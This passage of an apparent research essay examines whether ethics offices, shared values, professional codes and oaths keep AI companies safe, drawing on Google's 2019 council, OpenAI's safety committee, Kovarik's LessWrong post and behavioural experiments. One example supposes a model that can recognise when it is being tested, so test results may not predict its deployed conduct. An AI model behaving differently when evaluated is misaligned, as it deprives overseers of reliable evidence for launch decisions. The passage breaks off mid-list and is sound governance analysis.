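An office needs to meet all three conditions to some degree. Many fail the third, and technology companies have closed ethics teams without any apparent disruption. Biddle and colleagues think an office becomes central only when the company is under pressure that the office helps it handle. This pressure can come from customers and the public, from governments, or from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers who threaten to resign. Shared values therefore have an indirect role, because committed staff can give an ethics office power it would otherwise lack. But Biddle and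 colleagues consider all these kinds of pressure hard to sustain.

Even a powerful office may not be good enough. An under-resourced office does its job properly but is too small to oversee the whole company. A selectively committed office requires ethical review but lets a product skip it when a deadline approaches. A co-opted office may make sure that researchers get their subjects' consent but use its authority to cover up misconduct elsewhere in the company.

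The three conditions also measure how much a company needs an office, which is not quite the same as how much good the office does. A unit that prepares documents for a regulator might be expert, irreplaceable and central without ever changing a product. Biddle and colleagues list questions that would help to expose such a unit: whether projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused, how many people it has compared with the research teams, and whether the company can fire them. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer, and that failing to do so is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof.

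### Google's advisory council

Biddle and colleagues apply their account to a council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, named eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former diplomat, and planned four meetings that year. He said that the council could not veto projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

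Critics immediately objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, as MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reported. Another invited member declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council.

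The council most clearly failed the condition of centrality, because it was outside the company and development teams would have been free to ignore its advice. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called a seat on it "an unpaid, toothless position". Biddle and colleagues add that the council did not appear to be coping with uncertainty, which would have required some influence over decisions. Google evidently thought it could replace the council, since it promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council closed too soon to have a record, so these criticisms apply to its design.

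Google could fairly reply that it meant the council to complement its internal reviews. Walker said the company already vetted AI projects and had chosen not to supply facial recognition technology because of possible misuse. Even if the council was symbolic, those reviews may not have been. The episode also suggests that Google's employees had more power than its advisers, as Biddle and colleagues would expect of workers who are hard to replace. But the employees had asked only for James's removal, and the council's closure gave them no new say over Google's products.

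OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, has much more authority. It began in 2024 by making recommendations. Within months it gained the power to delay releases, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Under the 2025 agreement with Delaware, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance.

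The committee can delay products and has done so, which makes it more than symbolic, but it may be under-resourced. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. Every member except Kolter also sat on the board of the business the committee oversees, which increases the risk of co-option.

### The reply from defenders of shared values

Defenders of shared values point out that medicine's safeguards have not prevented serious abuses. Doctors in Nazi Germany experimented on prisoners, sterilised people against their will and killed patients. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Mittelstadt concedes that professional standards have not entirely prevented such failures. Defenders argue that if these abuses could happen in a profession with such a long ethical tradition, AI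 companies should not expect similar institutions to secure ethical conduct.

This history helps the defenders less than it first appears to. Many of medicine's safeguards were responses to these abuses, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the US National Research Act of 1974. The Tuskegee study also continued until 1972, 25 years after the Code, which suggests that written principles achieve little unless someone enforces them. The German case is better evidence for the defenders, because there the state's power and sanctions supported the doctors' crimes.

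Defenders also argue that an ethics office depends on the values of the people around it, because it can stop only what it learns about. In June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The attack on Hugging Face followed. The staff may have misjudged the danger, but someone in their position who was hiding a lack of good values could deliberately keep the evidence from the safety committee. Such a person could also get a seat on the committee or persuade its members to ignore evidence. A second office set up to supervise the first could be abused in the same ways.

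Sceptics can accept that every safeguard relies on somebody's values and still ask how much that person must give up to act on them. Suppose nobody would detect a breach, so the expected penalty is zero. An employee with v = 8 who would lose 20 by delaying a launch will let it go ahead. An outside reviewer with v = 5 who would lose only 4 will stop it, despite caring less. A company can therefore get better decisions from people with ordinary values by giving the power to decide to those who would lose little by saying no. The Delaware agreement takes a step in this direction by barring the chair of OpenAI's safety committee from the board of the for-profit business.

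## The case that good members do not make a good organisation

Even if the people who make the final decision on a launch can safely say no, hundreds of other employees decide what to build, what to test and what to tell those people. Some critics of AI companies accept that nearly all of these employees are decent, but still think the company as a whole may act badly. In their view, a company's conduct depends on how it combines its members' beliefs, choices and work, and the result can be one that hardly any member wanted.

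*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post by Vojta Kovarik on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to AI. Kovarik imagines a company with two options. One has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, while the other is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, because it loses everything either way. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, it loses 10% of that value on average with the dangerous option and 20% with the safe one, so the dangerous option is better for business.

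Kovarik describes several ways in which a company might take a dangerous option even though almost any employee would prefer the safe one, none of which requires anyone to be malicious. Companies compete, and the most successful ones will tend to have structures and habits that protect their profits. Kovarik presents these mechanisms as proof that such a company could exist, and does not claim to know how much each of them matters in practice. In the comments, an OpenAI employee who writes as leogao compared them with life inside OpenAI. These are one person's impressions, but that person has seen the hiring and the departures.

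### Hiring people who see little danger

A company can hire people who honestly underestimate a risk. Suppose that a project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that engineers' estimates of this chance are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. The average estimate is right. But if engineers refuse to work on anything they consider riskier than 5%, only a quarter of them will take the job, and their average estimate will be 2.5%. Everyone on the project will underestimate the danger, even though they are all acting on their values.

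A company can end up with few staff who worry about AI risk even if it doesn't screen applicants, because worried people stay away. Leogao called selective hiring "very real" and said that many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Others who care a lot become very stressed and leave. Leogao guessed that the vast majority of the staff did not take the risk of extinction seriously.

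This complicates the argument for hiring people who share a company's mission. The weight v that someone gives to a norm depends on what they believe as well as what they care about. An engineer who would do anything to prevent a catastrophe may still skip a test if they think the catastrophe it checks for is impossible.

Kovarik adds that a company could, even unintentionally, select people who are too shy to object, for example by looking for "culture fit". One participant in the discussion warned against pushing this reasoning too far, because a critic who finds no bias in hiring can always say that the bias is better hidden.

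Rapid growth makes it harder still to keep values shared. According to leogao, OpenAI roughly doubled in size every year, and recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old cultures and formed "little googletowns and amazontowns". Hiring only people who shared OpenAI's values would have made recruitment much harder. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) cites a mathematical model in which fast growth can fragment a company's culture, and the fragments may persist after the growth ends.

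### Keeping the facts apart

People who would otherwise recognise a danger may also lack the information to do so. In Kovarik's example, an employee has to know three facts to see the risk, and a different team knows each one. At an AI company, one team might know that a new model can often recognise a test. A second might know that customers will give the model access to their bank accounts, and a third might know that the decision to launch depends entirely on test results. Each fact sounds manageable by itself, but together they mean that nobody has good evidence of how the model will behave with customers' money.

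Leogao doubted that deliberate secrecy explained much at OpenAI, where information had rarely been restricted. But teams in a large company stop talking to one another unless somebody works to prevent it. Even when they talk, they may not change their plans without a lot of effort from senior managers.

Leogao thought that promotion and funding had more influence on what people worked on, and that both went to work that was obviously useful to the company. Safety research therefore did much better if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure in a model already on sale. A researcher worried about more distant dangers could keep their job and their convictions and still drift towards working on the company's immediate needs.

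### Waiting for somebody else to refuse

Kovarik argues that even employees who see the danger face a coordination problem. If the company dismisses or sidelines dissenters and replaces them with people who will comply, a lone dissenter suffers without stopping the project. A large group could stop it, but each member has a reason to wait for the others.

Suppose ten engineers all think a task is unethical, but each would refuse it only if three others had refused first. Nobody goes first, so all ten do the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that philosophers often treat norms as patterns of behaviour that self-fulfilling expectations keep in place. The engineers fit that description because each expects the others to carry on and, by carrying on, confirms their expectations.

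A slightly different group would do the opposite. Suppose that one of the ten would refuse alone, another would refuse after seeing one refusal, and a third after seeing two. The other seven still need to see three refusals. The first engineer refuses, the next two follow, and then the remaining seven join them. An outsider would probably conclude that the second group had far better values than the first, although seven of its ten members are the same.

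If the engineers in the first group knew about one another's doubts, they could agree to refuse together. Pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately doubt a practice but each believes that the others accept it, prevents this. Each engineer sees nine colleagues doing the task and concludes that they approve of it, and the colleagues conclude the same from watching that engineer. Each therefore expects that suggesting a joint refusal would annoy the others.

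In Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's (2023) model, people want both to do the right thing and to behave like others. On average, they do less than they think is right and believe that others do even less. For example, testers might think that an AI model needs eight days of testing, give it six, and suppose that their colleagues would give it five. A company would then overestimate its staff's conduct if it asked them what was right, and underestimate it if it asked them what their colleagues did. No one has yet tested this prediction in an AI company.

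Fear of dismissal may not be what keeps people quiet. Leogao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and called the circumstances complicated. Most of the worried employees who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Another commenter replied that a company that makes such people feel sidelined is in effect filtering them out.

These departures also affect the people who stay, because those who leave on principle are probably among the most willing to refuse. If the boldest engineer leaves the second group of ten, the remaining nine all wait for someone else to refuse first, and no one does.

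### Enforcing a norm against one's own beliefs

Employees sometimes go further than keeping quiet and punish colleagues they privately agree with. Li and Van den Steen explain why a rational person might do this. People at work depend on one another's decisions, so they prefer colleagues who share their beliefs and preferences. They can judge what colleagues believe only by how they behave, so anyone who wants to fit in has a reason to act as if they agree. Punishing a dissenter is one visible way to do so, and someone who declines to join in may reveal that they disagree too.

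The model has five employees, each of whom prefers one of two policies, such as speed or caution. Every employee publicly chooses a policy, and then all five vote openly on whom to remove. Anyone with a majority of votes against them leaves, and a randomly chosen newcomer takes their place. There are up to three rounds of voting. At the end, each employee takes a private action that the others cannot punish.

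Suppose that three of the original five employees prefer speed and two prefer caution. All five choose honestly at first, and the majority removes the two cautious employees. Two newcomers arrive who also prefer caution. An ordinary newcomer publicly chooses speed in order to stay, but the model also includes a few people who always act on their convictions. If one newcomer is such a person and chooses caution, the ordinary newcomer votes to remove them, even though both prefer caution. The ordinary newcomer acts cautiously only at the end, in private.

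This can happen only under certain conditions:

- **The organisation is attractive.** People have to want to stay. The leading AI companies, which pay extremely well, probably meet this condition.
- **Conformity in public is cheap.** Li and Van den Steen expect many norms about dress or choice of words, and far fewer about things that are costly to change.
- **Colleagues' choices matter to a moderate degree.** If they hardly matter, nobody bothers to remove a dissenter. If they matter enormously, people who disagree find the place so frustrating that they don't mind having to leave, and the company ends up with staff who really do agree.

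The second condition limits what the model can explain. It explains why an engineer might join in when others mock a cautious colleague better than why one might knowingly release a dangerous system. The mechanism can also support good conduct. If the original majority prefers caution, a newcomer who would rather hurry will test carefully and criticise colleagues who don't. But that newcomer will cut corners once nobody is watching, which makes them a concealed member.

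Over time, a norm can drift away from what members value. People follow it because of how they expect others to react, and as staff come and go they lose track of who really supports it. Eventually every sincere supporter may have left while everyone else continues to enforce the norm. Even someone who knows this cannot be sure that their colleagues know it too, so they may go on conforming to be safe. Li and Van den Steen think that such an extreme case is unlikely but that milder versions are a real possibility. (Management writers have illustrated the idea with an experiment in which monkeys stop one another from climbing a pole for bananas, but Li and Van den Steen found no evidence that it ever took place.)

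An AI company's staff could therefore keep rushing launches even though few of them still like doing it, or keep up safety rituals that few of them still believe in. Where the gap between the norm and private opinion is large, showing people what their colleagues think may change the norm quickly.

The argument is mostly theoretical, but Li and Van den Steen cite a 2018 study of how closely employees' emails came to resemble their colleagues'. Employees who never adopted the common style were more likely to be forced out, and those who adopted it and later dropped it were more likely to leave voluntarily. This fits the theory, although email style is very different from a moral norm.

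### A release that most reviewers oppose

Honest reviewers can still produce a decision that most of them reject. Suppose a company will release a model only if both its tests and its safeguards are adequate, and it asks three reviewers whether they are.

| | Adequate tests? | Adequate safeguards? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
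| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reviewers reject the release by two to one if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass by two to one and the release goes ahead. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

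The conflict can be sharper if the company also requires adequate security as a third condition. If each reviewer rejects a different condition, all three conditions pass even though every reviewer opposes the release.

A better voting system would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that if a method of combining judgements accepts any rational set of individual views, gives every member equal weight and treats all propositions in the same way, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything those answers imply. Groups therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements, for instance by letting a chair decide or by agreeing in advance that the votes on the conditions will settle the matter.

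The reviewers can also require a larger majority. With three linked propositions, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes on each one rules out contradictions. In the example, no answer in any column has more than two-thirds, so the reviewers reach no collective view. List and Pettit worry that a group with such a rule would rarely get anything done. This matters less for a safety committee, because the company can hold back a model until the reviewers agree.

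The theorem proves that the dilemma can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it does. Three reviewers in one room would probably notice that two of them opposed the release and talk about it. The danger is greater when one team signs off the tests and another the safeguards, because nobody may ever ask for a vote on the release. Choosing how to count the votes is also a form of power, since an executive eager to launch could ask for separate approvals rather than a vote on the release.

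### Many hands

So many people contribute to a large project that it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. According to *What's my role?* (2024), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and his examples include the 2007 banking crisis and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that a software company may have no single person who answers for all the decisions about a product. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of it and often rely on code from elsewhere. Machine learning involves still more people, from those who define the problem to those who monitor the finished model.

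Standards that are reasonable for each part can allow too much risk for the whole. Suppose that ten teams each accept a 1% chance of a serious fault in their own component. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. None of the teams agreed to a risk that large, yet each met its own target.

Some evidence suggests that engineers do divide responsibility in this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a 2023 interview study by Widder and Nafus, in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they controlled. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests that engineers may concentrate on the quality and safety of a particular product while managers concentrate on revenue, so that nobody is responsible for wider harms. Engineers who do notice these harms may have little influence. *No One to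 Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, adds that people shift blame to colleagues, users or the AI system itself.

One reply is that the company can pay even when nobody can identify a guilty employee. The philosopher Philip Pettit had worried that people could form a company to do something bad and arrange it so that none of them was fully responsible. Hasnas (2019) answered that damages, fines and lost reputation are more than enough to prevent this. These penalties give owners and executives a reason to be careful. But in the compliance condition, engineers respond to the penalties they expect to face themselves, and a fine on the company may have little effect on the person whose shortcut caused the harm. A company can reduce this problem by deciding, before work begins, who will answer for what. *What's my role?* proposes a method for doing so in safety-critical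 systems.

### The developer whom the company can replace

An engineer who knows exactly what they are responsible for may still see no point in refusing the work. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting this could worsen the tool's performance. The developers tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. The example is a generalisation from many conversations at conferences, where developers asked whether they should risk their jobs over such problems.

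Strümke and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which society would be best off if every developer refused unethical work, but each developer has too much to lose to refuse. Leogao reported hearing people at OpenAI justify their work in a similar way, saying that if they didn't do it, someone else would.

Whether a developer refuses to take part in a harm can depend heavily on their replacement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the developer values preventing the harm at 100 and would refuse only if the expected benefit exceeded what they would personally lose.

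| Situation | Chance that refusing prevents the harm | Expected benefit | Cost to the developer | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement is ready | 5% | 5 | 20 | No |
| The replacement is slow to arrive and less skilled | 25% | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| Any replacement must follow the same professional code | 80% | 80 | 5 | Yes |

The developer cares equally about the harm in all three situations. But not everyone reasons this way. A person who thinks it wrong to take part in discrimination, whatever anyone else does, has the same reason to refuse even when a replacement is available.

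The second row draws on a footnote in which Kovarik concedes that replacing a dissenter causes delays and that the new person is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired them in the first place. Kovarik therefore encourages people not to comply with things they oppose, but insists that the coordination problem is real. Refusal should set a company back most where expertise is rare and rivals are close behind, as in much of the work at leading AI companies, and far less where the task is routine.

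Strümke and colleagues favour the remedy in the third row. Like Mittelstadt, they want to license developers of high-risk systems, but they would also license developers of medium-risk systems and unite all AI developers in a single profession with one code. An employer would then gain little by dismissing someone for refusing unethical work, because every qualified replacement would have to refuse as well or risk losing their licence. Putting ethicists into development teams would not have the same effect, because the ethicists would be employees who could lose their jobs.

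A common code might also help companies that want to be careful but fear losing business to less careful rivals. If no company could find developers for unethical work, none would gain an advantage from it. Strümke and colleagues consider regulation necessary, but they think a common code would be more stable than regulating companies alone, because companies would look for loopholes.

Strümke and colleagues also acknowledge serious obstacles. It is unclear who counts as an AI developer, competing organisations might publish different codes, and large technology companies might influence their content. They admit that professional codes may have less effect than they believe. A licence would also do little to stop a company from moving the work to a country that did not require one. A developer who doubted that other licence-holders would honour the code would still have reason to wait for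 somebody else to refuse first.

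## Do codes, oaths and ethical culture change what individuals do?

The licensed profession that Strümke and colleagues propose would need a code that developers follow. Software engineers have had a code of ethics since 1972, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted the one it later revised in 2018. Defenders of shared values would expect engineers to make better decisions with such a code in front of them, while sceptics would expect little difference, because reading a code changes neither an engineer's authority nor the penalty for ignoring it.

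### A code in front of the engineer

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 difficult cases, many taken from questions programmers had posted online.

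The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases. One was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. In that case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. In another case, 5 of the 49 and 6 of the 56 would have taken company data home on a personal hard drive.

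This experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general statement of values, not with no statement at all. Each group had only about 50 people, so a gap in any one case had to be nearly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Participants also only said what they would do, which can differ from what they would actually do, although 40% of the professionals admitted that they would help to cheat a test.

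Knowing about a real scandal may have mattered more than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, so the students who mentioned it may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's view that a profession needs precedents as well as principles.

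### Promising to be honest

Taking an oath involves making a commitment as well as reading a text. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their own earnings. A 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so participants could keep more by reporting less. Most first agreed to an oath by ticking a box or typing it out, while a comparison group did not.

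Ten of the 21 oaths clearly increased honesty. The most successful was a promise to be honest about income from the task, which participants were about to report.

| Oath | Under-reported their income | Declared no income | Share of tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 9.4% | 21.9% |
| A promise to give honest information in the study | 27.5% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| The same promise, made as "an honest person" | 27.8% | 7.7% | 17.9% |
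| A promise to report income from the task honestly | 18.5% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

Young (2025) explains in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that the 11 oaths without a clear effect mostly appealed to people's character or alluded vaguely to their social responsibilities. The researchers think specific wording makes it harder for people to rationalize a lie. A company's list of values resembles the vague oaths more than the successful one. "Humanity first" gives a tester no particular statement to be honest about, unlike "I ran this test and have reported every failure."

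Across all the oaths, the effect was small. Its d was 0.09, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results had found a d of 0.27, but Zickfeld and colleagues point out that journals may have favoured successful experiments, and that correcting for this could lower the earlier figure to 0.14. This problem is common in psychology. A comparison of 15 meta-analyses with large replications on the same topics found that the meta-analyses' effects were, on average, almost three times as large.

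Results from smaller studies vary a good deal. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, and it worked better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit (d = 0.13) across a series of experiments, but in one of them the oath made people less honest. Field trials aimed at reducing tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results.

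The tax game's main weakness as a guide to behavior at work is that it ended soon after people made the promise. A tester at an AI company might sign a statement in January and face a launch deadline in June, with a manager waiting for the result. In the experiment, oaths worked slightly better when people took them immediately before reporting than when they took them earlier, which suggests that a company should ask for a signature when the decision is being made.

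### Bankers reminded of their jobs

Employees absorb norms from a workplace whether or not they sign a code or oath, and these norms may be bad. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal looked for this effect in 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked 61 of them about their work, to bring their professional identity to mind, and asked the other 67 about topics such as how much television they watched. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but people were paid only if their total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

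Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but honest reports should average close to 50% wins. Bankers asked about television reported 51.6% wins, and those asked about their work reported 58.2%. If half of their tosses lost, the bankers asked about work misreported about 16% of the losing ones. The researchers estimated that 26% of the bankers in this group had cheated. Similar questions had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries, which led Cohn and colleagues to blame the business culture of banking.

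This result is an average, and some of the bankers probably cheated while others did not, according to the University of Zurich's summary of the research, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). The summary also warns against concluding that bankers are dishonest people, since they were honest on average when not thinking about work.

*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of their jobs had no significant effect. Among the Asia-Pacific bankers who did not know of the earlier research, those reminded of work reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten, and the others 5.2.

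Participants in the new experiment could win at most about $140, compared with $200 in the old one, and the reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. To check the reminder, the researchers asked people to complete words such as "_ _oker". They expected those with banking on their minds to write "broker", but many wrote "cooker", a local word for a stove. A bigger problem was that only two of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached took part, both of them commercial banks. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) suggests that only banks confident in their culture may have agreed.

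Cultures may really differ from bank to bank, or the first result may have been partly luck, since it came from only 128 people. Either way, we can't assume that a finding from one bank applies to the whole industry, or that a finding from one AI company applies to another. The experiments also measured the effect of a brief reminder of work, which may be much smaller than the effect of working somewhere for years.

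### Two descriptions of the same firm

A few words about a company's ambitions may also affect decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments that Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson ran with more than 400 people in total. Participants considered situations in which a firm could improve an AI system's performance, but doing so would make the system less fair or its decisions harder to understand. Some read that the firm, which worked in digital marketing and retail, was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field. Others read that it wanted to maintain its position as a well-regarded firm.

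People who read about the ambition to lead were more willing to compromise on responsible AI. They also thought it less important for the firm's AI to be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination. This ambition therefore seems to have changed both what they thought was right and what they were prepared to do. Kirshner and Lawson suggest that one compromise makes the next easier to justify.

Their findings are directly relevant to companies that list boldness alongside safety. But the participants were deciding for an imaginary firm, with no colleagues to answer to, and the university's account describes the differences as noticeable without giving their size. Real employees hear many messages about goals, so one sentence may matter less to them, though it could matter more if the company repeats it every week and pays bonuses for it.

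### Codes on paper and codes in force

Experiments like these isolate one influence at a time. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined more than 30 years of research on how the person, the issue they face and the organisation around them influence unethical choices at work. They found that all three matter. Simply having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer of them in organisations that enforced their codes.

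Several of these causes were more strongly linked to what people did than to what they said they intended to do. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that people may act unethically on impulse more often than theories of careful calculation predict. Experiments that measure intentions, such as the ACM study, therefore don't necessarily exaggerate an organisation's influence and may understate it.

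Schell-Busey's (2009) meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, was more favourable to codes. It found that codes, enforcement and support from top managers each had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour. The two syntheses disagree about whether codes alone help, but agree that enforcement does. A code without enforcement can be very weak. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could benefit from deals with the company.

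Sceptics can cite the evidence on enforcement in their favour, because enforcement raises the expected penalty, p × s. Defenders can reasonably reply that enforcement also raises v. When a manager disciplines a successful salesperson for lying, colleagues learn that the company's rules on honesty are enforced, and some of them may come to take honesty more seriously. The meta-analyses cannot separate these two explanations, although only a higher v would improve conduct that nobody can observe.

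Schell-Busey recommends relying mainly on persuasion and keeping sanctions for cases that need a stronger deterrent. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, also considers factors beyond a code's existence, such as its content and how often the company communicates about it. These proposals fit the oath experiment better than they fit the idea that a company can publish its values and expect employees to follow them.

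### Culture as employees describe it

Most of what researchers know about whole workplaces comes from questionnaires. Researchers who study ethical climate usually ask employees how the people around them decide what is right. In a caring climate, people consider everyone's wellbeing. In a principled climate, they follow rules, laws or their own moral principles. In an instrumental climate, they look after their own interests or the company's. Studies have often linked caring and principled climates with better conduct and instrumental climates with worse conduct, but the results are inconsistent across countries. In Hong Kong, for instance, an instrumental climate was associated with a stronger preference for fair procedures.

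Ethical culture appears to predict misconduct better than climate does, according to *Ethical Culture in Organizations* (Roy, Newman and colleagues, 2023), a review of 89 works. In one of the larger studies, Cabana and Kaptein surveyed 1,378 employees in 180 teams at a single British firm. According to the review, unethical behaviour was less frequent in teams with a more ethical culture, and members of those teams were more inclined to report it.

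Another study by Kaptein surveyed 341 managers in the Netherlands and 682 people who reported to them. Six of the eight aspects of ethical culture it examined were associated with less unethical behaviour, including the example set by managers, openness to discussing ethical issues, and whether employees had the means to behave ethically. The clarity of ethical standards was one of the two that had no significant link with behaviour. This weakens the case that a clearly written code improves conduct, although a company may need clear standards before it can enforce them.

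Surveys such as Cabana and Kaptein's have a serious weakness because the same people describe both the culture and the conduct. If two colleagues see the same things at work, but one has just been promoted and the other passed over, the first may rate the culture higher and remember fewer breaches. A researcher comparing their answers would then find that a better culture goes with less misconduct, even though both colleagues were describing the same team.

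A simple model shows how large this error can be. Let C be a team's true ethical culture and M its true level of misconduct, and suppose they are completely unrelated. An employee's mood m raises their rating of the culture and lowers the misconduct they report:

reported culture = C + m

reported misconduct = M − m

If C and M each have a variance of 1, and mood is unrelated to both, the correlation between the two reports is

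−var(m) / (1 + var(m))

With var(m) = 0.5, the correlation is −0.5/1.5, or −0.33. Many researchers would call that a moderate link, and in this example it is entirely due to mood.

Averaging a team's answers reduces the false correlation if the members' moods are independent. With eight people, about the average team size in Cabana and Kaptein's study, the variance of the average mood falls to 0.0625 and the false correlation shrinks to −0.06. But averaging doesn't remove a mood the team shares, for example after the company cancels its project. It is safer to ask one group of employees about culture and measure conduct in some other way, such as through audits.

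Even accurate answers would leave cause and effect unclear. A good culture may prevent misconduct, or employees may think less of the culture after seeing misconduct. Following teams over time would help, and Roy and colleagues call for more research of this kind. Several studies in Finland have followed employees for years, but they focused on outcomes such as stress, engagement and staff turnover rather than misconduct.

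### The values on the website

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found no link between the values that large American companies proclaimed on their websites and the companies' performance. Companies did perform better where employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, 2020) compared companies' official values with employee reviews on Glassdoor. Companies that officially emphasised a value did not, on the whole, get better reviews for living up to it.

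Neither study measured misconduct, and profitable companies can behave badly. People who write online reviews may also be unusually pleased or angry. But if stated values generally shaped what happens inside companies, employees should notice, and these employees mostly did not. An applicant who wants to know whether an AI company is honest should therefore give little weight to the word "honest" on its recruiting page, and much more to what current staff say about its managers.

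### Fewer breaches, but how many are left?

The best oath in the tax game reduced the share of people who cheated by about two-fifths, from 31.3% to 18.5%. This would be a major success for a tax authority, which cares about the total amount lost. But an AI company often needs all of its test reports to be honest, because a single false one could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Suppose a launch depends on one report from each of ten people, who act independently and cheat as often as participants in the tax game. Without an oath, the chance that all ten are honest is 0.687^10, or about 2%. With the best oath, it is 0.815^10, or about 13%. Professional testers would presumably cheat much less often than anonymous online participants. But if a norm halved their rate of false reports from 2% to 1%, a company that relied on 1,000 reports a year would still expect ten false ones.

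An oath's average effect can come entirely from people who were wavering, while those the company has most reason to worry about behave as before. In the compliance condition, suppose the expected penalty is 5, the cost of following the norm is 10, and an oath adds 3 to v, the weight a person gives to honesty. Someone with v = 3 cheats without the oath, because 3 + 5 is less than 10, but complies after taking it, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. Someone with v = 0 reaches only 8 with the oath and still cheats.

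The oath seems to have had a wider effect in the tax game, where the share of people who declared no income fell by about half. Even so, nearly one in 20 of those who took the most effective oath promised to report their income honestly and then declared none. They behaved just as concealed members do, and an observer could not have used the promise to identify them, because everyone else had made it too.

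### A trial inside an AI company

Researchers could settle much of this with a randomised trial in which they measured conduct directly. They would assign whole teams, not individuals, because colleagues talk to one another. There could be four groups:

- **No change.** Teams carry on as before.
- **Values.** Managers regularly remind teams of the company's commitment to safety.
- **Specific promise.** Each tester signs a statement, for every test, that they ran it and reported all failures.
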